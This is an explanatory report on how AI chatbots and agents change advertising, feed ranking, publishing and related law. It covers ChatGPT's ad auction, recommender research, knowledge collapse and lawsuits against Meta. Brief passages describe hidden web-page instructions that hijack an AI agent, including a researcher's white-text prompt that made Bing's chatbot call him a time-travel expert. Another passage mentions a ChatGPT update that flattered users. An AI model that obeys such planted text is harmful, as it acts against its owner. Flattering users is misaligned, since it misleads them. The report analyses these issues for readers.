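Advertising revenue per user is also small. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in October, so $3 billion a year comes to $2.50 each, although many of them see no advertisements. A subscriber to the $20-a-month Plus plan pays $240 a year. OpenAI advises advertisers who pay by the click to start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5, so $2.50 per user is less than the price of one click at those bids. Advertising income on this scale depends more on reaching people when they are about to buy something than on keeping them on ChatGPT for hours.

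OpenAI also has advertising space it can't fill. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that OpenAI had turned to two outside firms whose software advertisers use to bid on ad space. Longer conversations probably add little advertising revenue while space goes unsold, but they would add more if demand caught up with supply.

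### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

In October 2026 OpenAI described the system that selects its advertisements. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), it works roughly as follows:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its content.
2. It uses these to search an index for advertisements that are close matches.
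3. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
4. Further checks assess whether each candidate is eligible, relevant and likely to engage the user. Filters apply the advertiser's targeting and budget and OpenAI's policies, and remove duplicates.
5. An auction determines the placement and the price.
6. A last check drops an advertisement that is inappropriate or arrives too late.
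7. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the advertisement appears below ChatGPT's reply.

Osmundson (2026) notes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the model in the third step tracks what the user wants over several messages. If someone asks about Santa Fe and later says "somewhere cheaper, with a kitchen", such a model can infer that they want a place to stay. Advertisers can supply "context hints" that describe the conversations or topics where their product might be relevant, but these hints do not guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation. If the user allows personalisation, the system also draws on their wider use of ChatGPT.

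OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". It gives no formula, but in the usual version the software multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Here is an invented auction below a conversation about recipes:

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
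| Grocery delivery | $3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Meal kit | $5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Cookware | $4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The grocery company wins although it bid the least. It pays 2.0 ÷ 0.9, or about $2.22 a click. An irrelevant advertiser can still win by bidding enough, unless the earlier checks remove it.

This part of ChatGPT is a recommender system. Like X's feed, it picks from existing items by combining a prediction about the user with a value that somebody has set. The main difference is that a language model interprets the conversation.

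OpenAI runs its advertising system on services, models and code separate from those that produce answers. If the advertising system fails, the answer still arrives on time. The advertising system receives information about the conversation, but OpenAI says advertisements do not influence the answers.

Even when the advertising software is separate from the model that answers questions, advertising revenue can still influence the answers, because the same company decides which version of the model to release. If it preferred versions that brought in more advertising revenue, the answers could gradually become more commercial without any advertiser's text reaching the model. Nothing published suggests that OpenAI does this. Outside researchers could test for it by asking the same shopping questions from free accounts with advertisements turned on and off, but this comparison would miss a change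 that OpenAI made for all users.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles before the launch:

- Advertising should support the company's mission by making AI more accessible.
- Advertisements do not influence answers, and carry clear labels.
- OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and does not sell them users' data.
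- Users can turn off personalisation, clear the data used for advertising, and always have some way to avoid advertisements.
- "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

OpenAI also said that during the test it would not show advertisements to users it believed to be under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

The last principle comes closest to addressing the attention economy, and Advisor Perspectives thinks it will be among the hardest to keep. It covers only one measure of engagement, time spent, so a company could keep this promise while trying to increase daily visits, messages or clicks on advertisements. The promise would mean more if OpenAI published the measures it uses to choose between versions of ChatGPT.

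An advertising format that OpenAI introduced in October tests the spirit of the principle. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows large visual advertisements that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, describes this as bringing advertising to the processing time between prompts. OpenAI isn't prolonging anyone's visit, but it is selling users' attention while they have little to do except wait. The format also gives OpenAI slightly less reason to make image generation faster.

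Anthropic has promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of advertisements. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant with no advertising would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one funded by advertising would also have to consider whether the conversation was a chance to sell something. People reveal more to chatbots than to search engines, and they may not know whether a recommendation has a commercial motive.

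That example applies to advertising that affects answers, which OpenAI says it does not allow. Anthropic's other arguments also apply to advertisements shown separately from the answers. It argues that these advertisements would give a company a reason to increase how long people spend and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic adds that developers do not yet understand well how a model's goals affect its behaviour, so the effects of a new commercial goal would be hard to predict. It also argues, citing the history of products funded by advertising, that the incentives tend to expand once revenue targets depend on them.

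The record so far partly supports that last argument. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) thought the first advertisements looked fairly harmless, but compared them to early advertisements on Google and Facebook and noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add formats and ways of buying. Within eight months, OpenAI had added payment per click, tools that track whether people go on to buy, custom audiences and the visual format. It has not withdrawn any of its five principles. In March it reported, without giving figures, that advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust.

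Anthropic has a commercial interest in the contrast with companies that run advertisements. It earns its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions, so it gives up less by refusing advertisements than a company with a billion mostly free users would. It accepts that other companies might reasonably decide differently and says it will explain its reasons if it needs to revisit the policy.

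Refusing advertisements does not remove the problems that come from training chatbots on user approval. ChatGPT had no advertisements when the April 2025 update made it flatter people. Claude users gave thumbs-up ratings unusually often to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. Advertising may add to these problems.

### An intention economy?

Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, researchers at Cambridge, argue that the more important change is in what companies sell. Their argument, which Conversable Economist quotes at length, goes roughly like this:

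1. People tell chatbots what they plan to do, and the way they talk reveals more than they mean to say.
2. A language model can combine these signals with other data to infer what someone wants now and may want later.
3. Companies can auction the chance to act on those intentions, including ones the person has not yet settled on.
4. The model can also influence the intentions, by flattering the user or steering the conversation towards a sale.

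In one example, an assistant says, "You mentioned feeling overworked, shall I book you that movie ticket?" An advertiser has bid for the suggestion, and the model has worded it to suit the user. The same method could promote a political candidate.

When they published the paper in December 2024, Chaudhary and Penn called the intention economy more aspiration than reality. Much of their evidence came from what technology companies were saying and building. The University of Cambridge's examples include a 2023 request by OpenAI for data that expresses human intention and an Apple framework that helps apps predict what a user will do next. These examples are weak evidence of a plan to sell intentions, because any assistant has to work out what its user wants before it can do a task such as booking a table.

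ChatGPT's advertising system is a better test, and it fits the first two steps fairly well. OpenAI tells advertisers that people describe their goals, priorities and limits to ChatGPT. A language model infers the user's intention from the conversation, and an auction follows.

Advertising in chatbots resembles search advertising, which has existed for a quarter of a century. Someone who types "cheap hotel Santa Fe" into a search engine has stated an intention, and advertisers bid to appear beside the results. A conversation with a chatbot can reveal more, such as a budget, a bad knee or a nervous travelling companion, and the system can use these details even if no advertiser anticipated the user's wording. This improves targeting considerably, but the advertiser is still buying a labelled space next to information that the user asked for.

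OpenAI says that it does not share conversations with advertisers and gives them only totals, such as views and clicks. The user's intention helps decide which advertisement appears, but advertisers are still buying a moment of the user's attention.

The third step is only partly present. Personalisation lets the system use past chats, so a plan someone mentioned last week may affect what they see today. There is no evidence that ChatGPT takes the fourth step, steering conversations on behalf of advertisers, and the separation between the two systems should make this harder. But the products could move closer to it. In January OpenAI said that people might soon be able to question an advertisement directly, and in August it promised to explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users. A user who chats with an advertisement is talking to software that works for the seller,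 which search advertisements have never offered.

The system may also be worse at inferring users' intentions than the theory assumes. In August, MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported that advertisements appeared in conversations on unrelated subjects and that clicks on them led to disappointing results. OpenAI cites a retailer that earned three times what it spent, but neither this example nor MediaPost's data is a representative sample.

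Conversable Economist only partly accepts that any of this is fundamentally new, noting that Vance Packard wrote about the manipulation of consumers' desires in 1957. The strongest argument that it is new depends on the fourth step, which has the least evidence.

### Advertisements trained on clicks

Language models can also serve the older advertising business by writing advertisements. Meta has a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text, and *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of training it on clicks.

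The researchers began with pairs of old Facebook advertisements that had the same image, title and target audience but different wording. They treated the text with the higher click rate in each pair as the preferred one, and used these preferences to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by almost the same procedure as RLHF. Thousands of Facebook users therefore supplied the preference judgments without knowing it. The model tended to write too much, so the researchers added a penalty for length.

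For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers either the new model, AdLlama, or one trained only to imitate good examples. AdLlama raised the share of views that led to a click from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or two more clicks per thousand views. The relative increase was 6.7%, but the results are compatible with anything from just under 1% to about 13%. The number of views did not measurably change, so advertisers got more clicks from roughly the same amount of attention.

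Better wording may not explain the whole increase. Advertisers who had AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, and Meta's delivery system favours whichever version performs best. More versions give it more to choose from, even if the average text is no better. The test also compared AdLlama with another language model, so it does not show that AdLlama writes better advertisements than people do.

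Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to train on easily. They do not report whether the new text was accurate or whether people who clicked were glad they had. In El and Zou's experiments, training on simulated shoppers slightly increased misrepresentation in sales pitches. A company that measures only clicks would miss such a change.

AdLlama was trained on a single batch of past advertisements. Jiang and colleagues suggest training it further on the results of its own advertisements, which would resemble Meta's repeated tuning of its AI characters. They also propose using the method for emails, product descriptions and customer service. It would work equally well for the introductions that a language model writes for advertisements in ChatGPT, but a model trained to attract clicks would be unlikely to keep them neutral.

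## When software reads and chooses on people's behalf

Someone who asks an AI agent for the day's news no longer has to scroll through a feed to find it. But the newspapers that reported the news may lose a visitor and some of the advertising revenue that pays for their reporting. AI agents could therefore ease the competition for people's attention and also weaken the institutions that depend on that attention.

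### Agents as recommenders

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, make a moral case for replacing today's recommender systems with language models that work for the user. They find four faults in current recommenders:

- **Surveillance.** Because the software learns from records of who engaged with what, companies have to track everyone.
- **Concentrated power.** The largest platforms have the most data and so the best recommendations, which attract still more users.
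- **Narrow evidence.** Clicks are a poor guide to what people want on reflection, and reveal nothing about what kind of public debate they would like.
- **Weak control.** The software learns from pauses and clicks that people barely notice making, and few people use the settings that would correct it.

A language model can choose posts by reading them, without knowing who clicked on them, and it can ask users what they want. Lazar and colleagues' design has four parts: a written description of the user's preferences, which the user can inspect and correct; a record of what the user has already seen; a way of finding new items; and a model that uses the other three to choose what to show. Someone who visits X only because AI researchers post their papers there could have an agent search research archives, newsletters and forums instead. The agent could also follow friends across several networks,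 so the user could leave one network without losing touch with them.

Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, calls software that reads and chooses on people's behalf an "Attention Guardian". He compares language models to engines that run on oil, because they draw on "fossilised" data that people have already produced and don't constantly need new clicks. He expects the major platforms to stop agents from browsing for their users, so agents may have more success on social networks built on open protocols.

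Lazar and colleagues consider several objections. Language models cost more to run than recommenders that engineers have refined for two decades, though the cost is falling. Searching the whole web may require a central index, which would bring back some of the concentration. Many people would rather have a feed that requires no effort. If agents did most of the reading, social media could become a "ghost town" where people no longer see what others enjoy.

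Lazar and colleagues are least convincing on security. A web page can contain hidden instructions that hijack an agent reading it, and the agent may hold a detailed description of its owner. They call this threat serious but not clearly worse than the status quo. But a manipulative post in a feed has to persuade a person, while a hijacked agent could send a message or buy something before its owner knew.

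### Steering a feed in plain language

A less ambitious approach keeps the existing recommender and lets users tell it what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add one term to the usual weighted sum of predicted actions:

new score = usual score + w × predicted match with the user's request

The weight w determines how much the request counts. Suppose someone who often clicks on celebrity gossip asks for thoughtful history videos:

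| | Usual score | Match with request | New score if w = 0.5 | New score if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity quarrel | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| History video | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.30 |

In this invented example, the history video comes first only if w is above 0.625. Platforms usually set such weights through A/B tests, though Carroll and colleagues suggest that users could set this one themselves. A company that judged its tests by engagement might offer the text box but give users' requests too little weight to affect the ranking.

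Asking a language model to compare each request with billions of items would cost far too much, so Carroll and colleagues do most of the work in advance. They tested the method on films:

1. One language model wrote requests of the kind that users might make, and another rated how well various films matched them. This produced 220,000 examples.
2. The researchers used the examples to train two models that turn requests and films into lists of numbers. Multiplying the two lists together gives an estimate of the rating.
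3. They calculated the films' numbers beforehand, so a new request needs only one calculation by a language model and some multiplication.

The request can then influence which items the system retrieves, as well as their order. When the researchers asked for "Movies with a green ogre", the first two results were *Shrek* films.

In a simulation, Carroll and colleagues tried to turn one person's top ten recommendations into another's. Ordinary filters for genre and decade closed much of the gap between the two lists, and written requests closed about 30% to 45% of what remained. They also had 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, try the recommender with written requests and filters, and with filters alone, for eight minutes each. Participants rated how easily they could express their preferences at 6.2 out of 7 with requests and 3.2 without. They rated their satisfaction with the recommendations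 at 5.7 with requests and 4.9 without.

The paper reports that this did not reduce engagement. Participants marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting with requests and 14% without, but a study of 19 people could easily miss a drop that would matter to a company. Marking a film as interesting is also very different from spending an evening on a feed. The researchers gave the request 0.995 of the weight and the person's rating history almost none. A platform would probably choose a compromise between the two, and the study does not show how people would like that.

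The Letterboxd users were film enthusiasts who had come to the session to look for films, but people scrolling at midnight may not ask for anything. In Shirali's model, users need an easier way to steer the algorithm. Written requests provide one, but people still have to decide to use it.

### Reranking a live feed

Researchers can also use a language model to change a feed without the platform's cooperation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to the researchers' server, where a language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between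 the parties. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile.

The researchers ran two experiments side by side. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other it added more of them. Each had a control group with an unchanged feed. The changes began after three days of normal use and lasted a week.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
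| Exposure to hostile posts | 91% lower | 23% higher |
| Warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | 2.1 higher | 2.5 lower |
| Anger while scrolling, out of 100 | 5.1 lower | 5.1 higher |

Piccardi and colleagues note that two points is about as much as Americans' feelings towards the other party had cooled in three years. The comparison makes a small and uncertain effect sound larger than it is. For the group that saw fewer hostile posts, the results are compatible with anything from almost no change to about four points. The researchers measured this effect the day after the experiment ended, when they could no longer detect the differences in anger and sadness.

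Even so, the experiment adds evidence beyond the null results from Facebook in 2020. A chronological feed changes many things at once, whereas Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they suspected of causing hostility. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their use of X, so few can have been adjusting their answers to please the researchers.

The effect on engagement is less clear. The 2024 paper found no statistically significant change, although people shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.2% of the posts they saw, compared with 5.0% in their control group. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the version later published in *Science*, reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. If the drop in likes is real, it is about 16%, and Pinterest counted gains of less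 than 1% as successes. The loss could therefore matter to a company even if a trial of this size can't confirm it.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested the same approach for longer. The researchers chose alternative ranking methods through a competition and ran them for six months, during and after the 2024 election, in the browsers of 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X. They report that polarization fell without a loss of engagement. If so, the platforms had less to lose from this kind of ranking than critics of their business model usually assume, which makes it harder to explain why they had not already adopted it.

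### Who would pay, and whom the software would serve

According to Stanford's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues built their tool with research grants, partly from the American and Swiss national science foundations, and have released the code so that others can build their own ranking systems. A permanent service would need a source of income other than research grants.

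The cost per person may be modest. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day. If a language model could check a post for a hundredth of a cent (an invented figure), checking them all would cost about 47 cents a month. An individual might gladly pay this, but a platform with a billion users would have to spend about $470 million a month on something that might reduce its advertising revenue.

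A company that charges users for an agent has a reason to please them, but the people who most need help with a feed may not be the ones who buy an agent. If advertisers pay instead, the company has a reason to let them influence what the agent picks. Selling places in an agent's shortlist of hotels could bring in more money than selling the labelled advertisements that now appear below ChatGPT's answers, because the user has left the choice to the agent.

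In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) warn that if the companies that dominate search, communication and commerce also control the agents, these "platform agents" would probably collect more data and make it harder for users to leave. They prefer "agent advocates", which users control. Their proposals include broad public access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns, and open standards that let agents work with different services.

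Who owns an agent matters partly because its bias is hard to detect. People can see an advertisement, but if an agent leaves out the cheapest hotel because that hotel pays no commission, the user sees a short, sensible list and can't tell that anything is missing. Outsiders could detect the omission by giving the same request to agents from several companies and comparing the results.

Lazar and colleagues accept that agents could become another way for technology companies to control people's lives, in finer detail than before. Their case is therefore mostly about what the technology makes possible, and gives less reason to expect that the most widely used agents will act in their users' interests.

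### Publishing without visitors

An agent that serves its user perfectly could still harm the people whose work it reads. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues explain in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) that publishers let search engines copy their pages in return for visitors. A chatbot that answers from its training data, or from pages it has just retrieved, may send them none. Commercial sites then lose advertising revenue, newspapers lose potential subscribers, and organisations such as Wikimedia lose the chance to ask for donations. If they publish less as a result, language models will have less to learn from.

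Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, collect several measurements of the damage from companies that monitor web traffic:

- About 60% of Google searches end without a click on any result. In search modes built around AI answers, the figure is 93%.
- Where AI answers appear in search, the share of people who click the top result has fallen from 27% to 11%.
- By mid-2025, Anthropic's crawler was copying 73,000 pages for every visitor that Anthropic sent to a website.
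- Some publishers report losing 70% to 80% of their visits from search.

The second figure is the most useful. A page at the top of the results for 1,000 searches would once have had 270 visitors and would now have 110, a fall of 59%. That fall would overstate the effect of AI if AI answers appear mainly for simple questions, which people can often settle from the results page anyway. The 60% also includes many searches that never needed a click, such as checking tomorrow's weather.

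The ratio of 73,000 to one shows how little Anthropic gave publishers in return, but not how many visits they lost, because a crawler may copy pages that nobody ever asks about, and one copied page can contribute to thousands of answers. The publishers reporting losses of 70% or more are probably among the worst affected. These figures show that publishers have a serious problem, but they don't provide a reliable estimate for the whole web.

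Publishers have begun to charge or exclude AI companies. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries over 16% of the world's internet traffic, started blocking AI crawlers unless a site's owner allows them, and introduced a system that lets owners charge crawlers per page. Larger publishers can negotiate licences. Sadeddine and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's deal with News Corp is worth $250 million over five years, but think it unrealistic for every blog and small newspaper to reach an agreement with every AI company. Large publishers will therefore probably be the only ones to recover some of their losses.

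Bandara and colleagues want to redesign the web so that agents are welcome. They start from the principle that an agent should have the same rights and obligations as the person it works for. The main proposals are:

1. An agent identifies itself, its user and its purpose whenever it requests a page. The site limits how fast the agent can read instead of blocking it.
2. Sites publish two versions of their content during a transition, one for people and one in a format designed for agents.
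3. Light use is free, and heavier users pay a subscription based on the number of tokens (fragments of words) that their agents read.
4. Each page carries a tamper-resistant record of where its content came from and how closely a person supervised it. This should stop AI systems from endlessly rewriting one another's text, which the paper calls "epistemic recursion".

The principle of equal treatment is hard to apply to free articles. Advertisements pay for these articles, and an agent ignores them, so its visit earns the publisher less than a person's would. Charging agents per token could make up the difference. If a person's visit to a 1,000-token article was worth 1 cent in advertising, the publisher would need to charge $10 per million tokens. But charging by the token gives publishers a reason to produce more text, just as being paid for readers' time gives them a reason to keep readers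 on the page.

The record of human supervision has a different weakness. Cryptography can show who signed a page and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the signer read it carefully.

### Writing for models

When software decides what people see, writers adapt to the software. *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization*, an April 2024 essay by Bruce Schneier and Judith Donath on Schneier on Security, traces this through the history of search. Early search engines looked for keywords, so spammers hid keywords in their pages. Google then ranked pages partly by how many other sites linked to them, so spammers created networks of sites that linked to one another. Honest writers adapted too, padding their work when a rumour spread that Google rewarded time spent on a page. Schneier and Donath suggest this may be why online recipes begin with long reminiscences.

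They expected a similar industry to grow up around language models, with companies paying consultants to get their brands mentioned favourably and politicians doing the same for their policies. One of their examples was Mark Riedl, a computer scientist who used white text on his website's white background to ask Bing's chatbot to mention that he was an expert on time travel. People couldn't see the message, but the chatbot read it and for a while described him that way.

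A company can try to influence a model in two ways. It can fill the web with favourable text and hope that developers train future models on it, which is slow and uncertain. Or it can change a page that a chatbot looks up when it answers, as Riedl did. This works faster, but the developer can also fix it faster. Bing's chatbot had stopped repeating Riedl's claim by the time the essay appeared.

Much of this is ordinary search optimisation with a new target, and language models may be harder to fool in some respects. Search engines used keywords and links as substitutes for reading a page. A model that reads the page can pick the ingredients out of a padded recipe, which makes the padding pointless. But a spammer who reached the top of Google's results still appeared in a list with competitors, and the user could try the next link. Someone who influences a chatbot's answer may influence the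 only answer the user reads.

The same tricks could be used against tools designed to help people. If many people used a language model to push hostile posts down their feeds, political campaigners would look for wording that the model would not classify as hostile. Piccardi and colleagues did not face this problem, because nobody writing posts in the summer of 2024 had a reason to adapt to a week-long experiment.

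### Knowledge collapse

Publishers write partly for money, but people also share much knowledge as a by-product of learning for themselves. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how good personal advice from AI could reduce this sharing until little common knowledge remains.

The paper distinguishes general knowledge, which is useful to everyone, from knowledge of a particular person's situation. Someone deciding how to invest, for example, needs to understand shares and bonds and know how much risk they can bear. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary by the Stone Center, the MIT research centre that published the paper, explains that people usually learn both at once and add to general knowledge as they do so.

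The argument has four steps:

1. The two kinds of knowledge are worth more together than apart. The more general knowledge there is, the more a person gains by working out how it applies to them.
2. An AI agent that gives accurate personal advice makes this effort less worthwhile, so people make less of it.
3. Each person's effort had also added a little to general knowledge. People ignore this when they decide how hard to work, because nearly all the benefit goes to others.
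4. General knowledge shrinks, which makes effort even less worthwhile. If people respond strongly enough to the change, the process continues until general knowledge has gone.

A much simpler model with invented numbers shows how the tipping point arises. Suppose a community has a stock of general knowledge, K, and a fifth of it goes out of date each year. If people study, they add 20 units a year, which keeps K at 100. The AI's advice removes a share, a, of the benefit of studying, so people study only if the remaining benefit, K × (1 − a), is greater than the effort, which is set at 30.

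| Share of benefit removed by AI | Knowledge needed before people study | A community that starts at 100 | A community that starts at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | Stays at 100 | Rises towards 100 |
| 50% | 60 | Stays at 100 | Falls towards 0 |
| 80% | 150 | Falls towards 0 | Falls towards 0 |

Moderately good AI does no harm to the community that starts with plenty of knowledge but ruins the one that starts with less. Very good AI ruins both. Nobody makes a mistake, since each person is right to stop studying when it is no longer worth the effort. Acemoglu and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model. They also find that welfare can be highest when the AI's advice is only moderately accurate. As accuracy rises, better advice at first helps people more than the loss of shared knowledge hurts them, but eventually the loss outweighs the benefit.

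The result depends heavily on how readily people give up learning. In the simple model, everyone stops at once. If a few enthusiasts carried on and added 5 units a year, K would settle at 25 instead of zero. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the paper, points out that nobody has measured how strongly people's effort to learn responds. It also objects to the fixed division between general and personal knowledge, and notes that earlier technologies prompted similar alarms.

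It also objects that Acemoglu and colleagues assume AI cannot produce general knowledge, but only their basic model assumes this. In an extension, AI generates new data, and some general knowledge survives even if people stop contributing. The collapse becomes partial, provided that the AI's data is not a perfect substitute for what people discover. That assumption is probably safest for practical knowledge that people must gain by trying things out, and weakest in fields where a computer can check the answer.

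The evidence comes mainly from two websites. Programmers used to ask questions on Stack Overflow, where anyone could read the replies, and the critique cites a 25% decline in this public sharing. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite research showing that people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects ChatGPT covers well. These declines fit the second step of the argument, but they do not show that programmers as a group now know less, since the site may already have answered some of the missing questions many times.

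The proposed remedies are drastic. Acemoglu and colleagues show that deliberately making AI advice less accurate could preserve people's reasons to learn. The Stone Center describes this as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI while public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy. According to the critique, this is politically infeasible. A government does seem unlikely to order a chatbot to give worse medical advice so that patients will read more about their illnesses.

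Both sides prefer the gentler remedy of making it easier for people to pool what they know. In the model, this always increases welfare and makes collapse less likely. But it matters who does the pooling. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that replacing several specialised AI systems, each trained on local or topic-specific data, with a single global one makes people's learning worse in at least one respect. A chatbot that everybody consults may therefore be a poor substitute for the many forums it displaces.

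Feeds did not have quite this effect. They competed with study for people's time, but they also brought readers and recognition to those who shared what they knew. An expert who answers questions on a public forum gets attention for it, and loses that reward when people ask a chatbot instead.

### Aligning institutions as well as models

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the AI gives each person honest and accurate advice, but the community is still worse off. Several researchers have concluded more generally that aligning each AI system with its user or its owner is not enough.

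*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should align AI systems together with the companies, markets and public bodies that use them. One of its many contributors, Ivan Vendrov, had argued in 2019 for treating recommenders as an alignment problem. The paper's main example is again a social media feed. A user wants meaningful connection with other people. The recommender records this as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the stock market as quarterly revenue. Everyone in the chain may do their job well, but the final measure no longer reflects what the user wanted.

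They give three reasons why such failures persist:

- The incentives at one level distort what people value at another, as in the chain from connection to revenue.
- People find it hard to express shared goals. Schools concentrate on test scores, for example, and public debate is then about raising the scores and not about what kind of citizens schools should help to form.
- Laws and democratic decisions take years or decades to change, while technology changes much faster.

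Edelman and colleagues partly blame how economists and engineers represent what people want. A list of preferences, such as the choices used in RLHF, records that someone picked A over B but not why, so compulsive scrolling looks the same as a real wish for company. Written principles for AI systems give more detail but leave vague words for the model to interpret. They propose "thick models of value", which would record people's reasons and how their values fit together. An assistant using such a model might learn that a user who asks about health cares about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible.

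The paper describes this approach as mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Better information also may not change how a company behaves. Facebook did eventually act on what it learned about reshares, but a company that understands what its users value may still earn more by giving them something else.

An obvious reply to Edelman and colleagues is that firms and markets had these problems long before language models. Their own examples support this, since engagement-driven feeds predate chatbots and teaching to the test predates both. If misaligned institutions are an old problem, societies already have remedies, such as competition law, professional standards and elections.

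The reply works well against the claim that a new kind of misalignment has appeared, but less well against the concern about speed. If a company's AI agents can find a gap in the rules in an afternoon and legislators need five years to close it, remedies that used to be adequate may stop working, even though the conflict of interest hasn't changed.

Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as institutions come to rely on AI, is a further difficulty for the reply. Institutions have often served people badly, but they have still needed people. A newspaper needs readers and a company needs staff, who can put pressure on it by complaining, refusing or leaving. An institution that can replace them with AI has less reason to listen, even if each AI system does exactly what its operator asks. Replacing staff also weakens many of the old remedies, which rely on people inside institutions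 who are willing to object.

Publishing offers an early example. A newspaper that earns most of its income by licensing its text to AI companies will focus more on what those companies want to buy and less on what its readers think. This is not entirely new, since newspapers funded by advertising have always had to please advertisers. But advertisers paid for access to readers, so a paper that lost its readers soon lost its advertisers too. An AI company buying text to train a model does not need the newspaper to have readers.

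Earlier machines also replaced workers, but people kept much of their influence as voters, as customers and in new jobs. Gradual disempowerment would be a different problem only if AI took over many of these roles at about the same time. To look for early signs, researchers could compare similar organisations before and after they hand decisions to AI, and check whether complaints from customers and staff still lead to changes as often.

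## Lawsuits, case reports and the reach of existing law

Courts have begun to test how far remedies for social media apply to chatbots. In 2026, American juries for the first time held social media companies liable for harm to young users, and most states settled similar claims against Meta. State governments then brought some of the same claims against OpenAI and added claims about what ChatGPT told people.

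### Two verdicts against social media companies

In Los Angeles a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley sued Meta and Google over depression and anxiety that she linked to compulsive use of Instagram and YouTube as a child. Her lawyers compared the apps to a "digital casino", pointing to infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters (Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026)). On 25 March the jury found both companies liable and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta owed $2.1 million of the punitive damages and YouTube $900,000 (Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026)).

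The money matters little to either company, but the case was a test for about 2,000 others. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and by mid-July both companies had appealed. In the second test case, Meta settled during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*).

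The jurors had to decide whether Kaley's compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems, which under California law means a factor that is more than trivial but need not be the only one. The companies pointed to abuse at home and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a cause. The verdict concerns one person's history, so it is compatible with the small average effects in the Facebook deactivation trials.

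A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million, most of it for treating young people. Newsday's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that the judge also capped the hours that people under 17 can spend on Meta's platforms and limited how its chatbots can interact with children. One court order therefore already covers both feeds and chatbots. Meta said it would appeal.

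Biedscheid did not order Meta to change its ranking algorithms. According to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), he found that such an order could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and with Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

### Meta's settlement with the states

Another trial against Meta began on 18 August in a federal court in California. The California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and his counterparts in other states alleged that Meta had designed features that drive compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the harm. The two sides settled in the trial's second week, and the judge approved the agreement. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists the terms for users under 18, most of which last ten years:

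- a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which teenagers can turn off only with a parent's permission
- a default block from midnight to 6 a.m., and muted notifications during school hours
- a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use
- hidden counts of likes, and the option to turn off autoplay and personalised ranking

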